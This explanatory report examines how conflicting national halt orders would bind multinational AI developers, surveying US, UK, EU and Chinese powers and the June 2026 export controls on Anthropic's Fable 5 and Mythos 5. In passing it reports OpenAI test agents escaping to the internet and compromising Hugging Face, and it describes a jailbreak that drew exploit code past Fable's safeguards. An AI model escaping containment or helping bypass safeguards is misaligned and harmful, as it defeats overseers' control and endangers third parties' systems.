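# Multinational AI developers and conflicting national halt orders

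## What is a halt order, and how can two governments' orders conflict?

A halt order is a binding government instruction to stop training, running, researching or giving access to an AI system. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable systems, rarely operate in just one country. A single developer may have its headquarters in California, a laboratory in London and rented machines in a third country where electricity is cheap. So a government that orders a halt may have authority over only part of the company, and another government may ignore the order or forbid the company to obey it.

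The problem became practical in 2026. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone (Perez, *The Law of Stop*, 2026). In July more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking the US government to "support an international effort" on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development (quoted in Fortune, 2026). In a passage reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories describe the competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for pacing development, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it the same day. By early December there were three serious proposals in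 Congress to let the US government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

Neither the employees nor the executives asked for a halt. The letter requests tools for later use, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". But a government with the power to block a model can order a halt, and the company it orders to stop will often be partly based in another country.

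### What a halt order acts on

A halt order requires people and companies to stop four things: the work of researchers, the use of chips, the use of model weights, and access to a running model. Some of these cross borders much more easily than others.

Chips are the easiest to locate. A training run, the process that produces a model, takes weeks or months on many specialized chips, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centers. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, treat computing hardware as the main point at which a government can intervene. They judge that periodic inspections of data centers and restrictions on what runs inside them face no technological hurdle. Chips that can prove their location to a distant authority did not exist even as working prototypes when they wrote. This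 matters across borders because inspectors need to enter the building, which a government can arrange at home but abroad only if the other government agrees.

Model weights are a much harder target. They are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and the model's code has enough to run it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top openly released models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors, but running it may take only a few. Checkpoints, which are saved copies of a training run, pose the same problem, because anyone with a checkpoint and enough chips can resume the run. A government can order a company to delete everything, but Barnett argues that once other states know a model exists, it may be infeasible to convince them that every copy is gone.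 California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run, the model and every derivative under the developer's control. Limiting the requirement to what the developer controls is sensible, but it leaves out copies held by anyone else.

A halt that stops the use of chips but not research will become less effective over time, because better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of capability. Estimates of that reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, which shows how poorly it can be measured. Barnett concludes that a restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need some limits on research too. Researchers can move to a state that refuses to cooperate, but few people are able to advance the frontier, so a government that quietly recruited them would have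 trouble keeping it secret. This scarcity offers less protection as AI systems take over research work, because a ban on what staff may do does not stop a model from doing it.

Access is the easiest of the four for a company to cut, at least while it runs the model on servers it controls. A halt on access is also the most likely to affect other countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers often build a system in one jurisdiction and deploy it in others. A government that switches off a model at home may therefore also switch it off for hospitals and banks abroad.

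A government could also order firms other than the developer to halt. Perez counts at least six places at which someone could interrupt a running AI agent (a system that acts through software tools), from the model itself down to the power supply. Different firms typically control these places, such as the developer, the business that deploys the agent, a cloud operator, a chip maker and an electric utility. A stop at one place can leave the activity running at another. Perez is writing about deployed agents, but control over training is also divided, so a government that cannot reach the developer may still be able to order the owner of the data center to halt.

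### Whom it binds, and where

The law treats a company as a person separate from its owners, a principle called separate legal personality. The company holds its own property, signs its own contracts, employs its own staff and is liable for its own breaches. A company that owns another is called the parent, and the company it owns is the subsidiary. The parent can usually decide what the subsidiary does, because it can vote out the subsidiary's directors. But the two are still separate legal persons, so an order addressed to one does not automatically bind the other.

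A branch is a foreign office that is legally part of the same company. An order against the company also covers the branch, because the branch is not a separate legal person. Two London laboratories doing the same work for the same American owner can therefore be in quite different legal positions if one is registered as a branch and the other as a subsidiary, which is a separate legal person.

The home state is the country where the parent company is incorporated. A host state is a country where the parent has a subsidiary, staff or equipment. Both can issue halt orders and write rules meant to apply outside their borders. International law permits this within limits. For example, a state may make laws for its own nationals abroad, or for foreign conduct that threatens its security.

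Enforcement jurisdiction is a state's power to make people comply, by physical force or penalties, and it normally stops at the state's own territory. Congress could forbid American citizens to train a certain kind of model anywhere in the world, but US marshals could not enter a data center in Slough and disconnect the computers without the UK's permission.

Despite that limit, a government can influence what a company does abroad by penalizing it at home. The United States could fine the parent company in an American court for what happened in Slough, or prosecute an executive the next time he landed in New York. How much pressure this puts on the company depends on what it has to lose in that country. A state that is home to the headquarters, the bank accounts and most of the customers can threaten a great deal, while one that only hosts some rented machines can do little beyond shutting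 them down.

Other governments tend to resent this sort of reach. Kamminga (2020) observes that a state's attempt to make and enforce rules for events outside its territory may bring it into direct conflict with other states, and that the United States and the United Kingdom have often disagreed about such attempts despite their shared legal tradition. The US has frequently claimed authority over events abroad since the Second World War, while the UK has long taken a restrictive view. A developer with its parent company in one country and its laboratory in the other could be caught in this disagreement.

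### Three ways for orders to collide

The example company is an invented developer whose US parent corporation owns a UK research subsidiary with 2,000 staff. The company is partway through a training run, with 50% of the work in US data centers, 30% in UK data centers and 20% in capacity it leases in Norway. It has copied the weights to all three countries. The United States is its home state, and the UK and Norway are host states. Norway is a host state only because of the leased equipment.

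**One state orders a halt and the other issues no order.** The company can comply by stopping everywhere, because no law requires the work to continue. If Washington orders the parent to stop the run and London and Oslo do nothing, the parent can shut down all three sites without disobeying any government. It may still owe rent on the Norwegian machines, but no government has ordered it to keep using them.

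When only one government orders a halt, the difficulty is mostly that government's, because the company may be able to continue elsewhere. If the US order covers only work on US soil, the company can lawfully carry on with half its computing capacity and two complete copies of the weights. If the UK orders the halt, its officials can reach the 2,000 staff but only 30% of the capacity. A company that wants to continue could relocate to avoid the stricter rules, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls regulatory arbitrage and lists among the cross-border problems of AI governance. Barnett warns that a state that slows its own AI development alone risks falling behind its rivals, so the government that issued no order may see an opportunity and not object.

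**One government orders a halt, and the other orders the work to continue or forbids compliance with the halt.** The second government might forbid compliance through a blocking statute, a law that bars people under its jurisdiction from obeying specified foreign laws or orders. For example, suppose the US orders the parent to stop the run at every site, and the UK, whose ministers regard the project as vital to national security, orders the subsidiary to keep its 30% going. The subsidiary's directors would breach the UK order if they stopped, but the parent would face US penalties if they carried on.

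The company cannot avoid a violation by stopping, because stopping is an offense in one of the two countries. But whether the orders conflict depends largely on where each is meant to apply. If the US order had covered only machines in the United States, the parent could have shut down its half of the run while the subsidiary kept its share going. This would have satisfied both orders, at least on paper. Courts have a test for whether two laws truly conflict in this way, and companies have sometimes failed it after insisting that they could not obey both. A dispute can also involve a direct conflict in one host country and none in another. In this example, Norway has issued no order, so the company can stop the Norwegian part of the run without defying any government.

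**Both states halt, but on different terms.** The example company can satisfy both governments, for a while, by stopping everywhere. Suppose the US will allow a restart after 60 days if outside evaluators have tested the model, while the UK requires its own regulator's consent and sets no date. The company can wait until both governments allow a restart. Waiting costs money, perhaps a lot, but doesn't break any law.

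The company cannot always resolve a conflict by following the stricter order. If the US tells it to preserve the weights as evidence and the UK tells it to destroy every copy, it cannot obey both, even though both governments wanted the same run stopped. The preservation order in this example is modeled on the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the House introduced in July 2026. The bill would require the weights and telemetry (the system's operating records) to be preserved after a government-ordered stop.

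Restart terms seem the most likely source of trouble, since hardly anyone has written any. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including statutes, technical standards and companies' own policies, and found none that says who may authorize a return to service or on what evidence. Two governments that halted the same run would each have to improvise conditions for restarting it, and they would probably lift their orders at different times. If the US lifted its order first, and the UK order applied only within the UK, the parent could resume from a checkpoint on the 70% of capacity in the United States and Norway, leaving the UK as the only country with a halt in force.

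## Which governments can order a halt today?

None of the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union or China has a law written to stop a dangerous training run. The EU and China can take a model off their own markets. The US can use export controls to restrict who has access to a model, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. Beyond that, American and British officials would have to stretch an emergency statute written for other purposes, or ask the company to stop.

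Only seven of the forty instruments in Perez's survey, which covers the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, contain a binding stopping requirement. Even a binding requirement may not give a government the power to order a halt. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to have "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", but manufacturers can meet this design requirement without any official having the authority to stop the system.

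Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. When the harm was to information, the economy or society, the obstacle was usually a gap in law or institutions. When the harm was physical, or the system was an AI agent, people usually lacked the technical means, so a minister with complete legal authority might still be unable to intervene. These findings depend on the language models' judgments about whether a stop was possible, so the proportions are rough.

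### United States

Congress has not passed a law for stopping AI systems, and the state laws that Perez reviewed require reporting, assessment or disclosure but do not give anyone the power to interrupt a system. The president would need a statute to order a halt, because the Supreme Court held in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution, even during the Korean War. Two existing statutes are obvious candidates, but both are poorly suited to halting AI systems.

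The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put government orders ahead of other customers' orders, and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. The Act is meant to get things produced, but its allocation power comes closest to a halt, because the government could take chips from a training run and assign them to defense work. Officials would need a real defense use for the chips, though, and the developer could continue on other machines. Willful disobedience carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The prison term might worry an executive, but the fine is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing. President Biden used the Act in 2023 to require reports on the largest training runs, but the requirement didn't give the government a way to stop them.

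The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 has much heavier penalties, up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. He can then block transactions and property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Any threat from an American company training a model in Texas would be domestic, so the act would not cover it.

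For the example company, the 1977 Act would be more useful against the foreign half of the run than the American half. A president could bar the parent from paying its Norwegian landlord or dealing with its UK subsidiary, because foreign persons have an interest in both transactions, but neither ban would itself shut down any machines. The work in US data centers would be the hardest to stop, unless officials could find a foreign investor or customer with an interest in it.

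Executive Order 14,409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, recognizes the risks of frontier models and agents but does not specify who may order a halt. Under section 3(c), nothing in that section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing new models. An official who wants to block a model has to find authority in other laws, whose powers this wording does not cancel. The order's only firm enforcement provision applies after the damage has occurred, directing the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

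Informal pressure has been quicker. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to delay the release of GPT 5.6, and OpenAI complied under protest. Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024. Microsoft, Google and xAI had made similar arrangements by May 2026. No statute specifies when the government can make such a request, and there is no penalty for refusing. So far these requests have concerned the release of models, not their training.

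A request from Washington can have a wider effect than an order, because a company that agrees to wait can apply the delay in every country without Washington having to show that it has authority there. But the company will have acted voluntarily, so if a foreign customer or government objects, it will struggle to argue that it had no choice.

The three main proposals in Congress would replace some of this improvisation, but none is law yet. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford, each would combine evaluations, the power to block a model, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

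- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A company could finish training before it needed permission.
- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards, even in its revised form.
- **The SAFE AI Act** comes closest to covering training. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

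The AI Kill Switch Act is also still a bill. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and supporters will have to introduce it again.

### United Kingdom

The UK government accepts that it cannot currently order essential services to act against a cyber threat. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which it introduced in November 2025, would give it that power. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) describes the Bill as still progressing through Parliament on 28 November 2026, four days after the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments. Even after Royal Assent, the final step in making the Bill law, ministers will need secondary legislation (detailed rules made under an act) to bring the power into force.

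The UK government's *Power to direct regulated entities*, a policy paper updated in March 2026, describes a power that would let the Secretary of State direct a regulated company to do something, or refrain from doing it, within a set time. The minister must consider that a "security or operational compromise" of a relevant computer system, or the threat of one, creates a risk to national security, and that the direction is necessary and proportionate. Regulated companies include data centers, some digital services, larger providers of managed IT services, and suppliers that regulators designate as critical.

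This means the minister could address an order to the building's owner rather than to the AI developer. For the example company, a direction to the UK data centers could stop 30% of the run, but it would not necessarily bind the research subsidiary, whose 2,000 staff could keep using machines elsewhere.

On the ordinary meaning of the words, a dangerous training run that goes to plan would not meet the trigger, because the trigger concerns the condition of computer systems and the run compromises none. The chips work, the network is secure, and the data center provides the service its customer pays for. The danger lies in what the finished model might do. The government's hypothetical example involves a hostile state hiding in an essential service's network, which is very different from a developer training a model on chips it rents.

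Some dangerous runs would qualify. If a foreign intelligence service broke into the data center to steal the weights, that would clearly be a compromise. A minister could also act on evidence that a model was likely to break out of its developer's controls, which is a realistic possibility. Perez recounts that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in an internal test found a way onto the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Similar behavior during a run in Slough would be at least a threatened compromise.

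The case would be much weaker if the minister feared that the model would help someone design a pathogen, or would speed up AI research so much that no one could supervise it. Neither involves a compromised computer system. Courts would probably allow the minister some latitude, because the test is what the minister "considers". But the company could seek judicial review, and its lawyers would ask which system was under threat.

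The maximum penalty is 10% of turnover or £17 million, whichever is higher, with up to £100,000 a day for a continuing breach. For a multinational, the maximum depends on whose turnover counts. The government intends to presume that only the turnover of the company that received the direction is relevant, and to list factors that would make the rest of the group's turnover count too. If a UK subsidiary had a turnover of £200 million and its group had £20 billion, the maximum would be £20 million on the subsidiary's figures and £2 billion on the group's. A parent company that badly wanted to finish a training run might accept the smaller penalty and continue.

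The government later proposed to widen the power. Its amendments in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), dated 26 August, would let ministers direct other providers of essential goods or services, once regulations had specified them. They would also let ministers forbid such a provider, on national security grounds, to use a particular vendor's products, even if the vendor is based abroad. Such a direction could require action outside the UK. If the vendor were an AI developer, the direction would stop some of its British customers from using its products but would not halt its training.

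**The shutdown amendments.** Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, worked with the campaign group ControlAI to propose a more explicit power. His amendment, recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would have allowed regulations letting the Secretary of State shut down data centers, or AI systems that they run, in an "AI security or operational emergency". ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* reports support from more than ten MPs across parties. The Commons sent the Bill to the Lords in June without the amendment. Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron then proposed a revised version, which appears in the UK Parliament list of 21 August.

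Their version would apply to AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services, so it could cover a foreign developer because of its British users. AI providers, as well as data centers, would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, hold regular emergency exercises, and report on the incident and fix its causes before restarting. Failure to meet these duties could bring up to two years in prison. Ministers could also gain the power to close premises and turn off systems themselves.

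This "last-resort" power would do little about a training run that had not yet caused harm. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that a compromise already existed, that an AI system had caused or contributed to it, and that it posed a catastrophic risk. The government's own direction power requires only the threat of a compromise, so a minister could use it earlier. The main advantage of the amendments is that they would require data centers to practice shutting down in advance.

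Baroness Kidron also proposed that the AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, approve certain AI products before companies offer them in the UK. Developers would have to show that a product could not cross "red lines" such as evading shutdown or replicating itself. Like the MONITOR Act, this proposal would control the release of products.

*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported in September that UK ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. On 19 October the government tabled a new clause on AI agents.

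Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that the powers Britain is seeking would let its government regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. If a British energy company or data center used a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, and officials could then inspect the developer, require tests and impose sanctions. Smith worries that this will delay access to the American models Britain depends on, and cites research that found companies already delay or withhold 7% of releases in the UK compared with the US.

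The government's account is narrower. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the purpose is to understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow. The two accounts are compatible, because a clause with this limited purpose could still cover a developer in San Francisco. Its reach will depend largely on the secondary legislation. But even the powers Smith describes, to inspect, test and punish, fall short of a power to order a company to stop a run. A penalty would also be hard to collect from a developer with no staff or assets in Britain.

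The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is the closest thing the UK has to a halt power today. It allows the government to make emergency regulations that prohibit specified activities or requisition property, so they could ban training runs or requisition the chips used for them. An emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen, and it must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or, in cases of war or terrorism, national security. The need must also be urgent, and existing law inadequate. It would be hard to classify a training run that might produce a dangerous model in three months as an emergency "about to occur". The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. The maximum prison sentence for breaking them is three months.

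The National Security and Investment Act 2021 has stronger penalties, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is higher, and prison for individuals. But it applies only when someone gains control of a company or asset, in which case a minister can freeze the deal during a review or block it. Assets include valuable information and techniques. In 2022 the government used the Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company, and it could plausibly stop a British laboratory from transferring model weights to a new owner. A minister cannot use the Act to stop a laboratory from continuing to train models under the same owner, because there is no transaction to review.

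### European Union

The EU has the clearest power to remove a model from the market. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request, where "necessary and appropriate", that the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before making a request, the Commission can open a dialogue with the provider and accept binding commitments instead.

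Under Article 101, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with the Commission's request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's power has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet the Act's requirements for those models.

The power covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. Selling access in Germany would bring the example company under this power, even though the company has no laboratory or data center in the EU.

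The EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission cannot use Article 93 to stop a training run. The Commission may still learn of a run while it is under way, because a developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the Act's computing threshold, currently 10^25 operations. If a developer kept its strongest model for internal research, there would probably be nothing on the market for the Commission to withdraw. The Commission could at most make clear that the finished model would not be welcome in Europe, which might discourage a company that needed European customers.

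A halt on national security grounds would be up to the member states, because the EU treaties leave national security to them. Halting a run spread across France and Germany could therefore require orders from both governments, each under its own emergency law.

### China

China's main rules also apply to services offered to the public. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, regulators can order a provider to correct a violation and, if it refuses or the case is serious, to suspend the service. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, can have foreign services that break the rules blocked within China. Other laws, including those on cybersecurity and data, add penalties.

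The measures exempt organizations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train a model for its own use without coming under the suspension power. China's Emergency Response Law might fill part of this gap, since it lets authorities close sites, restrict the use of equipment and suspend business activities that could make an accident worse. Like Britain's emergency law, it seems more likely to work after something has gone wrong than before. The Chinese government also has considerable informal influence over companies, so it may be able to halt work that its written rules do not cover.

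New Chinese legislation may extend the formal powers to training. In November 2026 China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). That life cycle would normally include training, but safety standards don't necessarily give officials the power to stop a training run. A model law that scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published in 2023 went further, proposing permits for both developing and providing AI on a list of higher-risk uses. Officials could then have refused permission before training began. The proposal does not bind the government, which is now writing the law.

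## What happened when the US ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals?

In June 2026 the US government wanted two of Anthropic's models taken offline but had no statute for halting an AI system, so it used export controls, the rules on what people may send out of the country or share with foreigners. The controls lasted 18 days. They restricted only foreign nationals, but for the first two weeks no customer anywhere could use either model.

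### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on Tuesday, June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 was the public version and had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that detect and block requests for dangerous hacking help. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only approved partners in Project Glasswing, a cyber-defense program, could use it. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected.

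On Thursday evening Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, told officials about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials too. Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government then called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no details. Digital Today, summarizing a Politico report, describes an earlier request to withdraw the models voluntarily within 24 hours.

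Anthropic did not withdraw the two models. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a license before any foreign national anywhere in the world could access either model. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

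City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that talks in Washington the following Monday ended with the restrictions still in place. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the list included more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained restricted.

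Lutnick withdrew the June 12 controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

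Perez's survey had found no rules for restarting a model, and in this case the officials who had stopped the models improvised the terms for restarting them. On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, had asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to lift the license requirement and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

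### The dispute over the jailbreak

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public account of the government's side. According to Rozenshtein (2026) in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Sacks claimed that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within weeks.

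Anthropic thought the finding was minor. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic's later review found that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. Every other model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

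Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but some support came from the government's side. *The Anthropic episode*, by the legal scholar Christakis, cites New York Times reporting that some of the officials involved later considered the document that raised the alarm misleading, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic reports that the same center tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

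The evidence therefore favors Anthropic on what this jailbreak could do, but it is less clear whether officials were right to worry. Only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using a model with Mythos's hacking abilities, and Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of those abilities. A narrow bypass might be an early sign of a broader one.

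*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two tests a government could apply. The first is whether a model lets an adversary do anything new, in which case GPT-5.5's performance matters a great deal. The second restricts any model with a sensitive capability, regardless of what else is available, on the grounds that nobody can recall a capability once it has spread. The Commerce Department never said which test it was using.

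Some reports gave another reason for the order, saying that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer notes that this account rests on a single source and that, according to Anthropic, officials never raised the issue. This explanation would, however, fit the legal provision Lutnick cited, which concerns foreign military intelligence.

### How an export rule applied to a chatbot

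The Export Administration Regulations are the Commerce Department's rules on exporting civilian goods, software and technology that could also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. For most controlled items, the bureau publishes a list that exporters check to see whether they need a license. AI models were not on the list. The Biden administration had issued a rule in January 2025 to control model weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May.

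The bureau can also leave the list unchanged and send one company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a license for specified exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, with no public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes these letters as a fairly regular way to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic was far broader, covering every foreign national in the world.

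The order could cover people inside the United States because of the rule on deemed exports. Under that rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's country. If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled source code to an Indian colleague on a work visa, that counts as an export to India. Citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons under the rule, so showing the same code to a green card holder would need no license.

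Lutnick cited two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act** lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- **Section 744.22(b) of the regulations** lets the bureau require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

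Neither fits well. The second concerns a short list of countries, but Lutnick also used it to restrict Canadians and Japanese. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave the fear about military intelligence some factual basis, but finds no precedent for a worldwide license requirement on that ground.

The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that they read section 4817 as requiring. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review. He said none was required because an "is informed" letter does not need the sign-offs that a license application does. He was speaking about these letters in general and did not explain why Commerce could rely on section 4817 without following that section's procedure.

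### Whether using a model is an export

Even if the models were controlled technology, Commerce had to show that giving someone access was an export. Weights are the clearest case because a developer can send them abroad as a file. Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself". If the example company copied a new checkpoint from Virginia to its London subsidiary, it would be exporting in the ordinary sense, and an "is informed" letter could require it to get a license first. The company's existing copies in the UK and Norway would raise a harder question, because keeping and using a file is different from sending one.

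A Fable user sends a prompt over the internet, Anthropic's servers run the model, and only the answer comes back, so the user never receives the weights. Commerce had long treated comparable services as outside its control. Mayer Brown cites three of the bureau's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which it would have had little reason to do if the bureau already had that power.

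Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies another problem with the definition of a release. The bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because it reveals nothing. The essay also compares a model's answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, but the regulations exclude object code from the deemed export rule.

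Commerce had two possible replies. The first is that access can transfer some of what a model has learned through distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The object code comparison weakens this argument, since people can also laboriously extract information from object code. The second reply, suggested by Rozenshtein, is that a model's instructions for building a cyberweapon might themselves count as technology, because the regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models rather than particular answers, and it did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone build.

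Under these arguments, Commerce had a good claim to control the weights but a weak claim to control ordinary use of the models. But Anthropic shut the models down because of the ban on ordinary use. If Congress enacts the Remote Access Security Act, it will remove much of the weakness in Commerce's claim over ordinary use.

### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Anthropic complied and did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued the federal government in Washington on June 23 to have the order vacated and signaled that it would also seek an injunction against enforcement (The Next Web, 2026). Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the 2018 Act and that the models' output was "informational material", which Congress has protected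 from some economic sanctions.

Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion filed, and the company dropped the case once access returned. No judge ruled on whether using a model is an export. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by her firm, Spencer Fane. This is an advocate's summary, but Legion's experience shows how hard it is to get a ruling on a short-lived order. Commerce could send another such letter on the same disputed theory.

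### Why a ban on foreigners stopped everyone

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. An internet address usually shows which country a device is in, so the company could have blocked connections from abroad, at least roughly, but an address does not show the user's citizenship. Anthropic could not tell a French engineer in Boston from an American at the next desk. Serving either one risked serving the French engineer without a license, so the company cut off both.

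This probably suited the government. Officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, including Americans, and Christakis doubts that any law clearly allowed them to order that. Export controls did give them authority over foreigners' access, and because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreigners, it withdrew the models from everyone.

The cutoff was therefore worldwide only because Anthropic did not verify its customers' nationalities. A developer that checked passports could have complied with the same letter by cutting off only foreigners. The June 26 letter approved whole organizations along with their foreign employees, so nobody had to check individual nationalities.

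### Foreign staff and British testers

The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, including those in its American offices. Many of the company's foreign-born workers needed the models for their jobs. Rozenshtein warned that such a rule might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government. The foreign staff waited two weeks for an exemption. As the second letter was worded, the exemption covered only Mythos 5, even though Fable 5 is the same model with more safeguards.

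The UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch by trying to break them. Although the institute belongs to an allied government, Anthropic would have needed a license under the order to let its staff use either model again. The institute therefore could not use Fable to check the claim that someone had broken the safeguards. The partial clearance of June 26 went to US organizations, so it did not restore the institute's access.

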